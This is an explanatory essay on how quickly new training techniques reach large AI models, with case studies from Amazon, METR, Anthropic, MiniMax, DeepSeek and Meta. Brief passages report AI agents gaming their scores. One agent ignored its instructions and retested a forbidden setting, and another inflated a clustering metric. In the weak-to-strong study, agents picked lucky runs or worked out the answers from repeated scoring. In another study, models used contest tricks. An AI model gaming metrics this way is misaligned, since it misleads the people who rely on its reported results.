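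The agents beat the engineers' versions of both systems. Engineers had spent four weeks on the first system, and the six books it placed closest included the customer's next purchase in 3.79 per cent of cases. The agents' best version reached 6.90 per cent on one day's purchases, but its average over 11 days is a fairer measure. That was 6.18 per cent, or 1.63 times the engineers' score. On the grouping system, a measure of similarity between books in the same group rose from 0.348 to 0.735. Amazon had not yet measured whether customers bought more books as a result.

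Many runs produced nothing useful. In the expensive system, 18 per cent of runs failed for technical reasons. One bug made a single chip do the work of several for more than ten hours. In the cheap system, eleven runs in a row timed out before anyone stepped in. The agent also tested 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions listed this as something that did not work and should not be tried again. It found it could raise the grouping score by creating more and more groups, until many of the smallest contained a single book. None of the 15 campaigns on that system met all three of Amazon's targets at once.

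Amazon added a second agent to repair code before each expensive run, and it fixed 14 bugs on its first use. A third agent suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled. One agent working alone had improved on the engineers' score by 10 per cent. The improvement rose to 45 per cent with the repair agent and 82 per cent with all three. These figures use the best day's score, and the later versions built on everything the earlier ones had found, so the extra agents may not account for all of the added improvement.

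Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering. This estimate appears to include the time engineers would have spent on the failed and repeated runs, so the true saving is probably smaller.

The expensive system also shows how soon machine time limits the pace of research. Sixty runs of 9 to 19 hours each, done one after another, take between three and seven weeks. The agents worked on that system for about ten weeks, so even if they had done their own work instantly, the runs would have taken a third to two-thirds of that time.

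### When a person becomes the better buy

In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents and people by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more, and on larger ones the person does. METR assumes that agents make faster progress at first but run out of ideas sooner than people do.

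Suppose, for example, that a person can make a program 1 per cent faster for every $2,500. An agent gains 1 per cent with its first $500 but only another 0.2 per cent with the next $2,500. After $3,000, the agent and the person would each have gained 1.2 per cent, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. But a developer should switch to the person after the first $500, because from then on the person gains more per dollar.

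METR measured horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. To estimate the cost of human work, it interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind other records. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of training time saved. METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each model over five days.

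GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the error reached the target.

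The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000 per 1 per cent, it would rise to $14,400. The contest's code had already been improved for years, partly by AI, so the agents might have done better on less polished code.

How the spending was split matters more for the adoption lag. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or a few hundred dollars per record, and one said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents used far more computation than people to find improvements of similar size, though METR probably encouraged waste by giving them constant access to 32 chips.

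### More agents, same chips

One chip can run 12 five-minute tests an hour, no matter how many agents are waiting to use it. Extra agents increase the number of tests only when chips are idle. Extra agents can still prevent failed tests, as Amazon's repair agent did.

Developers can run far fewer tests as each test gets larger. With 1,000 chips, a developer could run 288,000 single-chip, five-minute tests a day. If each test needs 8 chips for 14 hours, the same chips can run about 214 a day. Developers can therefore run the most tests at the sizes where each test is least informative, and some techniques show their value only with more compute.

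The hypothetical technique in the first section needed three weeks of labour and three weeks of machine time for small-scale validation. A large team of agents could cut the labour to a day or two. The machine time would fall only if the developer gave the technique more chips. This would work well for one favoured technique, because many small tests can run side by side, but the developer would have to buy more chips to do it for every technique at once.

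### Eight real successes and 23 false ones

Running more tests also produces more lucky results. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes, of which only 10 truly help. A change passes if it beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance. A useless change passes about 2.3 per cent of the time, so about 23 of the 990 useless changes pass. If each test has 80 per cent power, meaning that it includes enough runs to detect a useful change four times in five, 8 of the 10 useful changes also pass. About three-quarters of the 31 changes that pass are therefore useless.

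A threshold of three standard deviations leaves about one false success, but it also makes useful changes harder to detect. To keep the same power, the agents need more runs:

runs needed ∝ (threshold + 0.84)²

The 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard deviations, that gives 80 per cent power. Raising the threshold from two to three standard deviations takes (3.84 ÷ 2.84)² ≈ 1.8 times as many runs.

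The agents can remove the false successes with less compute by testing all 1,000 changes at two standard deviations, then retesting only the 31 that passed, with twice as many runs for each, all of them new. In the table, one unit of compute is enough to test one change at the lower threshold.

| Method | Real successes | False successes | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 8 | 23 | 1,000 |
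| Three standard deviations | 8 | 1 | 1,830 |
| Two standard deviations, then retest the 31 successes | 8 | 0 or 1 | 1,062 |

Retesting removes nearly all the false successes for 6 per cent more compute, but only if it uses fresh runs. If an agent repeats a test until the result looks good, as the models in InnovationEval did, the extra runs produce more false successes.

Autoresearch keeps any edit that lowers the error in a single run, which is a much looser rule than requiring an improvement of two standard deviations. At first, an edit with no effect would pass about half the time. Once a lucky run sets the score to beat, fewer useless edits pass, but real improvements also become harder to detect. METR did more than 40 reruns of every program with a claimed improvement, which is how it caught the false gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

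### A badly tuned baseline

Repeating runs doesn't help if the comparison is unfair. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in research on optimizers, where papers often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of those papers had run AdamW at the learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, choosing a better learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the new optimizers.

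The team then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers equally carefully. For each one, it changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved. It repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text. To measure another optimizer's speed-up, it calculated how much text AdamW would need to reach the same error as that optimizer. If the other optimizer took 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

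No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot had reported that Muon was nearly twice as fast as AdamW on models of similar size.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suggest that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the disagreement. When they adjusted the settings correctly for each model's size, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect adjustments, the advantage soon disappeared. Their explanation is plausible because small mistakes in the settings can matter a lot. A model's error falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power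 −0.05. A 2 per cent change in the error is therefore equivalent to about 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 per cent of the compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide the whole benefit of a good optimizer.

Agents could help a lot here, because careful tuning is dull work that people often skip. But each extra setting an agent tries takes compute.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

Tuning a large model directly would be too expensive, because trying 50 combinations of settings would mean paying for 50 full training runs. Trying all 50 on a model that needs a thousandth of the compute would cost 5 per cent of one full run. The developer then needs a rule for converting the best small-model settings into settings for the large model.

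The best-known rule is maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Each output of a layer is a sum over the layer's inputs, so a wider layer adds up more terms. If each parameter moves by the same amount as in a narrower layer, the wider layer's output changes more, and training can become unstable. With an optimizer like AdamW, μP therefore divides the learning rate by the increase in width, so a layer eight times as wide gets an eighth of the learning rate. Muon's orthogonalised updates already limit how much each direction can change, so the original version of Muon can keep the same learning rate at any width for square matrices.

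Moonshot's rule matches the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for this purpose, but Kimi K2 trained successfully with it, so a poor rule may waste compute without ruining a run. Even with μP, the best learning rate drifted with width for some optimizers until Qiu and colleagues added further corrections.

Whether a technique looks good or bad can depend on the rule used to set its learning rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested MuonH, a version of Muon that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed. With learning rates carried over by a new transfer rule, MuonH was 1.58 times as efficient as ordinary Muon at the largest compute budget tested. Without the rule, it was 0.70 times as efficient, although it had looked competitive in some of the smaller tests. A developer who saw only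 the second result would have dropped a technique that saves more than a third of the compute. However, the largest budget was only about a five-hundredth of K2's.

### Predicting the large result from small ones

Developers can also train models of several small sizes, draw a curve through the results and extend it to the size they want. This is scaling-law extrapolation. It uses the trend across sizes, so it can reveal a technique whose advantage is shrinking or growing. Wen, Hall and colleagues used the same idea to predict good settings. They fitted each setting to a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

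best setting = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

The constants α, β, A and B come from 12 combinations of model size and training length. For AdamW, the team checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings were almost as good as the best ones the search found.

Predicting which of two optimizers will win is harder, because the curves lie close together. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. But in the later comparison at 30 and 72 billion parameters, Muon matched or beat AdamW. The models and settings differed, so this doesn't directly refute the prediction, but it is a good reason not to reject a technique because it is predicted to do slightly worse. Extrapolation works best for choosing which techniques to test at a larger scale.

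### The danger of stopping early

Developers can also save compute by stopping unpromising runs early. If a developer starts 100 runs and stops the worst 60 after a fifth of their length, the experiment uses as much compute as 60 × 0.2 + 40 = 52 full runs. This saves nearly half the compute, provided that the runs that would have finished best are among the 40 that continue.

Early results may not predict the final ranking. Training software usually lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during this phase. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), for example, MuonH started slightly behind the standard version with weight decay and overtook it as the learning rate fell. At 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH finished 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew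 with longer training. A rule that stopped runs with weak early results could have rejected it.

Early stopping is safest for runs that have plainly failed, such as those whose error has shot up. When candidates perform similarly, a short run that includes the final drop in learning rate is a fairer test than the beginning of a long run. Of these ways to save compute, retesting the apparent winners and carrying settings over properly look most valuable, because they also prevent wrong decisions.

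### From small models to Claude

Anthropic tested how far agents' discoveries carry over to its own models. Its agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

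gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

The "score with correct answers" is what the same student scores after training on correct answers instead of the teacher's. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the chips.

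The agents did better when each was given a different starting direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar ideas, so adding copies added little variety. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky runs or work out the correct answers to individual questions. To check the results, the team tried the best method on new kinds of task. It recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse.

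The gains did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one method on it, which had recovered 78 per cent of the gap with the small models. Sonnet 4's score rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but some loss was likely anyway because the agents had searched for whatever worked on two particular small models.

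A follow-up project had more success. Anthropic asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the larger Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

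The winning solution used only about 2,000 training examples, so the agent could try it on a very large model without testing small ones first. Many post-training methods may allow this. Changes to pretraining usually do not, so developers still have to test them on small models until a change looks good enough for an expensive run.

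## MiniMax and DeepSeek: changes to attention tested in large models

Small tests can identify promising techniques, but some faults appear only in large models. The Chinese developer MiniMax got good results in small models from a form of attention that needs less compute, used it in two large ones, and went back to the standard form in October 2025. A month earlier, DeepSeek had released a model with a different form of attention that also needs less compute. DeepSeek added this form to a model it had already trained, so it didn't have to wait for its next pretraining run.

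### Why long texts cost so much

In standard attention, also known as full or softmax attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it. Token 1,000 needs about a thousand comparisons and token 2,000 needs two thousand, so the total grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of N tokens, each layer needs roughly this many arithmetic operations:

operations = 2 × query heads × numbers per head × N²

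With 64 query heads of 128 numbers each, attention over a text of 8,000 tokens takes about a trillion operations per layer. A text of a million tokens is 125 times as long and takes 15,625 times as many operations. Multi-query attention reduces the memory needed for keys and values, but it still makes just as many comparisons between queries and keys.

Sliding-window attention limits each token to the most recent part of the text, such as the last thousand tokens. Sparse attention lets a token use distant parts of the text too, but only a small selection of them. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for updating this summary in lightning attention, the linear kind that MiniMax used:

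S ← γS + vkᵀ

output = Sq

S is the summary, k and v are the new token's key and value, q is its query, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the influence of older text. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per attention head, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut, because turning its scores into weights requires each score separately.

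However, the summary loses detail. With γ at 0.99, a token's contribution falls below 1 per cent of its original size after about 460 more tokens. Heads with a higher γ keep old text for longer, but all of it still has to fit into the same 16,384 numbers.

Updating the summary one token at a time would also leave most of a chip idle during training. Lightning attention avoids this by dividing the text into blocks. It compares tokens directly within each block and uses the summary for everything earlier. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), the slow token-by-token updates probably explain why none of the leading open models had adopted linear attention in the nine years since it was first described.

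### The small tests that favoured a hybrid

MiniMax began with models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens each. Lightning attention matched full attention on most tests but did badly at finding a planted sentence in a long text. The team therefore put full attention back into every eighth layer. With 3 billion parameters, this hybrid scored 98.0 on the planted-sentence test. Hybrids that used sliding windows instead of lightning attention in the other layers scored at most 57.9.

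A larger test gave the same result. MiniMax trained a hybrid and a full-attention version of a 28-billion-parameter model, with 5 billion parameters active for each token, on a trillion tokens. The hybrid won on six of eight benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 6.8% against 4.6% for full attention. But both versions solved too few MATH problems for the test to show much about long chains of reasoning.

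In January 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Its hybrid design has 70 layers of lightning attention and 10 of full attention. Existing software could not run this design efficiently, so the company rebuilt its training and serving systems.

### Faults in the large models

MiniMax then trained Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens and used reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model, M1. The hybrid suited this work because M1 needed about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 to write a 100,000-token answer.

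At first, however, the reinforcement learning didn't work. The software that generated M1's answers and the software that trained it should have calculated the same probability for each token, but rounding made them disagree. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the rewards stopped rising as a result. The team checked the model layer by layer and traced the error to very large numbers in the output layer. Calculating that layer in 32 bits raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99, and the rewards began to rise. The problem had not appeared in smaller models with softmax attention.

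AdamW's usual settings caused trouble too. AdamW divides each update by the gradient size plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. Most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, so a constant of 10⁻⁸ would have made the updates about a million times too small. MiniMax reduced the constant to 10⁻¹⁵.

The company's next model, M2, used full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* in October 2025. He wrote that the Text-01 team had relied on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, standard tests at the time, and that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on all of them. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to find one fact before it can look up the next.

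MiniMax wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun still didn't know whether these tests would predict performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Changes to the training data added uncertainty, because an experiment on last month's data might have given the opposite result on this month's.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows in M2. It started with models trained on full attention, switched some of the attention to sliding windows, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results:

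| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The first three tests show no damage. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window version was also worse at most tasks that require an agent to work through many steps. Its score fell from 32.5 to 21.0 on one customer-service test but rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on another.

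Some of these differences are hard to tell from chance. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, full attention scored 53.4 and sliding windows 51.5, a gap of two tasks out of the 103 MiniMax used. Detecting a real drop from 50 to 48 per cent would take about 10,000 attempts by each model, using the two-standard-deviation threshold and 80 per cent power from the previous section. If every attempt used 100,000 tokens, a single comparison would require about a billion tokens per model.

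### The software was not ready either

In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text has a few thousand tokens, but existing programs for it spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. The summary it keeps of earlier text was also more sensitive to rounding than the keys and values stored by full attention, so it was harder to store in fewer bits.

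Two common ways of speeding up text generation also needed new solutions to work with a summary. In the first, providers save the keys and values for the start of a conversation and reuse them later. With full attention, they can cut this record off at any token. A summary mixes all the tokens together, so the software can return only to points where it saved a copy. The second, speculative decoding, has a small program draft several tokens for the main model to check. It has the same problem, because the software must go back when the main model rejects part of a draft. Sun expected engineers to solve these problems, but M2 had to work before then.

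### Were the hybrids a mistake?

Some people took M2 as evidence that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a reply from that October, pointed out that MiniMax had not said so. The author's team was still betting on hybrids.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released in October, also combined linear and full attention. Both used one layer of full attention for every three linear layers, whereas MiniMax had used one for every seven. Their newer kinds of linear attention could also replace old information in the summary, instead of only adding to it and letting it fade. These differences might explain their better results. But each model had only about 3 billion active parameters, less than a tenth as many as MiniMax's Text-01, so their results could not show what would happen at larger sizes.

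Sliding windows also worked at Xiaomi. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid that matched or beat full attention after its developers let each head ignore the available text when none of it was useful. Xiaomi designed its model with the windows from the start, while MiniMax added them to models that were already trained. Sun thought the late change was the problem, because some attention heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve information from far back in the text, and later training can hardly change them.

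Alibaba still used a hybrid in its 2026 Qwen model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, continued from K2's trained parameters and kept full attention. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-authored, describes the method. For each group of query heads, a small index scores all the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens. Full attention then runs on the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens. The model still stores every token's keys and values, so a later query can retrieve any of them exactly.

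At a million tokens, this method needs 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention. Almost nine-tenths of the remaining operations come from the index, which still scores every earlier token. The measured speed-up was smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text, partly because selecting blocks and gathering them from memory takes time.

MiniMax says M4, which followed in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses a newer version of sparse attention in all 68 of its attention layers. The company had therefore moved from full to sparse attention in well under a year. Its return to full attention in M2 looks like a reasonable decision for one training run rather than a lasting rejection of attention methods that use less compute.

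### How DeepSeek changed a trained model

DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention in February 2025. The method combines compressed summaries of the whole text, a selection of important blocks and a sliding window. A model learns to use all three during pretraining. DeepSeek's main model at the time, V3, already used a different attention design, so the company developed a simpler method that it could add to V3's successors.

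DeepSeek Sparse Attention appeared in V3.2-Exp in September 2025. It uses a small index to score each earlier token s for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Each j is one of the index's own small heads, and w sets how much that head counts for the current token. The model then applies its ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the team added the index:

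1. The team took V3.1-Terminus, which could already handle texts of 128,000 tokens, and added an untrained index.
2. It froze the rest of the model and trained the index to predict which tokens full attention gave the most weight. This took 1,000 steps of 16 long texts each, or 2.1 billion tokens.
3. It switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps of 480 texts each, or 943.7 billion tokens.
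4. It repeated the post-training it had used for V3.1-Terminus, so that it could compare the two models fairly.

The second step matters because an untrained index would choose tokens at random. By the time the model began relying on the index, the index already selected most of the tokens the model had learned to use.

The conversion took about 946 billion tokens, equal to about 6 per cent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Its share of compute was probably about twice that, because sparse attention on texts of 128,000 tokens still takes more compute per token than full attention on the short texts that make up most of pretraining. If DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, the conversion took roughly a week, compared with about seven weeks for pretraining V3.

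DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and users of Chatbot Arena rated the old and new models about equally. Many ordinary tests are weak evidence, however, because in a text of fewer than 2,048 tokens the index selects everything and the method is the same as full attention. The most useful results came from independent tests on long texts after the release. On one, AA-LCR, the new model scored four points higher than the old one. Releasing an experimental version let outsiders do part of DeepSeek's at-scale verification.

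Even a test on long texts can miss serious damage, so a developer who runs only one could approve a badly damaged model. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports experiments with versions of V3.2's index that use less compute. One version lost only 1.3 points on LongBench, which could be chance, but 20.4 on RULER. Another lost 8.6 points on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2.

### What a developer can add late

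Lai and colleagues compared adding sparse attention late with using it from the start. They trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens each. One version used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
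|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Reading web pages from images (VisualWebBench) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| Understanding video (EgoSchema) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

The converted model scored close to the full-attention model on most tests, but the version with sparse attention from the start did better on many of them. Each design had only one run, so luck may explain some of the differences. Conversion also saves little pretraining compute, because most of the pretraining is already done by then.

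Late changes work best when the altered model starts out giving nearly the same answers as the old one. DeepSeek achieved this by training its index first. When Google converted models to grouped-query attention, it started from averages of the existing keys and values. During M2's training run, MiniMax added two modules that predict tokens further ahead and copied their starting values from the main model. Modules that started with random values learned more slowly and temporarily made the model worse.

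By contrast, a sliding window immediately cuts off distant text that some attention heads have learned to use. Muon's main benefit is cheaper pretraining, which a developer can't get for a model that has already been pretrained.

A new overall layout usually needs a new training run too. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processes most of a prompt with only the first 20 of its 40 layers. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* reports that DeepSeek pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. DeepSeek waited until post-training to make one change, in which the first full index search in the later layers builds a pool of candidate tokens and the layers after it search only that pool.

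### How often a new design can enter

The two companies' releases show the difference between a new pretraining run and further training of an old model:

| Model | Release | New pretraining run? | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Yes | Full |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | Yes | Linear and full |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | No, 7.5 trillion more tokens | Linear and full |
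| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | No, 0.95 trillion more tokens | Sparse |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Yes | Full |
| DeepSeek-V4 | First half of 2026 | Yes | Compressed and sparse |
| MiniMax-M3 | By June 2026 | Probably | Sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Yes | Compressed and sparse |
| MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | Yes | Sparse |

DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention seven months after its first paper on the subject. If it had waited for V4, users would have waited more than six months longer. V4 made a larger change to attention. *DeepSeek-V4* describes some layers that merge the keys and values of several tokens into one entry, then select which entries to use. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and use all the entries.

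MiniMax's main models came out about six to nine months apart. If training runs start about as far apart as the releases, a technique that becomes ready at a random time would wait an average of three to four and a half months for the next run. Smaller models can provide extra chances to adopt it. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports that MiniMax released one smaller model, M3.1 Flash, between M3 and M4.

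DeepSeek also introduced a new design with V4.1-Flash, which it describes as the smallest model in a new family, and began phasing out the larger V4-Pro before V4.1-Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Starting with the smallest model gives the company experience with the design in daily use before it releases the most expensive version.

### Why large tests are slow

Training steps must run in order, so Kimi K2's 230,000 steps would take almost four weeks at ten seconds each. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size each extra token in a batch improves the model very little.

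More chips can make each step faster, but the chips also have to exchange results:

time per step = computing time ÷ increase in chips + communication time

Suppose a training step takes 14 seconds of computing and 2 seconds of communication. If communication time stays the same, doubling the number of chips cuts the step from 16 seconds to 9. Using 16 times as many chips cuts it to about 2.9 seconds, so the run is only 5.6 times as fast. In practice, communication often takes longer as the number of chips grows. Long texts add to the communication because a developer may have to split a single text between chips, as MiniMax did to train with texts of a million tokens.

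Some faults also can't appear until late in a run. M2 had learned from 19.9 trillion tokens, more than two-thirds of its pretraining, before MiniMax began to extend its texts from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 192,000. Without a separate experiment, the team couldn't have found a weakness at 128,000 tokens before then. Reinforcement learning starts even later. During that stage of M1's training, the ends of long answers turned into nonsense late in the training at each new length limit, so the team had to change how it weighted good and bad answers.

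### What automated researchers could shorten

Automated researchers could design better early tests. An agent could write thousands of multi-hop questions, remove those that small models can't answer at all, and look for the ones that reveal weaknesses early. But it would need results from large models to check its choices, and adding more agents can't create more large runs. If a developer has only three comparisons between large models, each with a clear winner, a useless test has a one-in-eight chance of picking all three. About 125 out of 1,000 useless tests would therefore look perfect.

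Agents could save more time on diagnosis. Sun's experience suggests that help would matter most there, because "discovering the real problems is often far harder than solving them." M1's rounding fault took careful investigation to find, but the basic check only requires running the same text through both programs and comparing the probabilities. An agent could do this for every new design before reinforcement learning begins. MiniMax already uses M2.7, a later version of M2, to investigate failed training runs.

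Conversion also reduces the computation needed for large tests. By the six-operations rule, training Lai and colleagues' converted model on its last 400 billion tokens would take less than two days on 256 H800 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Training on the full 3 trillion tokens would take about twelve days. A developer with a trained model could therefore try several kinds of attention side by side within a week. However, this method favours techniques that are easy to add late. A developer using it would probably have rejected the sliding windows that worked for Xiaomi.

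Suppose the last 16 weeks of the hypothetical technique's 52-week lag consist of 4 weeks of deciding whether to adopt it and 12 weeks of waiting for a training run. If the developer can adopt the technique late, by adding it to an already trained model during at-scale verification, the wait disappears and the lag falls to 40 weeks without any automation. Ten times faster labour then cuts the lag to about 19 weeks, a speed-up of 2.1 times, compared with 1.7 times when the developer has to wait. If the technique needs a new pretraining run, the 12-week wait remains unless faster work gets the technique ready for an earlier run.

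## Meta's Llama models: the cost of a failed run and the reasons for caution

Even when a technique has done well in tests, a lab must decide whether to risk an expensive training run on it. In 2024 Meta decided against a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3, seven years after researchers published the modern form of the idea. It adopted the design for Llama 4 in 2025, along with many other changes. The new models disappointed many developers, and Meta never released the largest one.

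### How mixture-of-experts models save compute

In each layer of a language model, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them.

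Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 128 experts to choose from, plus a shared one that handles every token. By the six-operations rule, pretraining Maverick on 22 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 24 times as many, but it would probably have learned more, so the compute multiplier is well below 24.

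The design also has drawbacks. All 400 billion parameters have to stay in memory, and when the experts are on different chips, the chips have to send tokens to one another. The router can also send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues described the modern version of the mixture-of-experts design in 2017. Google's Switch Transformer simplified it in 2021 by sending each token to a single expert. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open model of this kind, in December 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later.

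### Why Llama 3 stayed dense

Meta knew about the design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the 2017 paper and compares Llama 3 with a version of Mixtral. It explains that Meta chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". Meta also avoided the more complex kinds of reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2 model. Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips and moved training from its research supercomputer to its production clusters. At the speed Meta reports, the run would have taken about 67 days without interruptions.

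In one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, and only 47 of these stops were planned. The other 419 happened about once every three hours on average, and roughly 78 per cent of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

Chips can fail even when the model has a dense design, but Meta saw few sudden jumps in the error during training and never had to rescue a run that had stopped converging. With a less stable design, engineers would have had to work out whether each jump came from faulty hardware or from the model.

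Meta did accept other changes. Llama 3 used grouped-query attention and a larger vocabulary that cut the number of tokens in English text by about a fifth. Developers can test both changes on small models, and neither is likely to ruin a training run.

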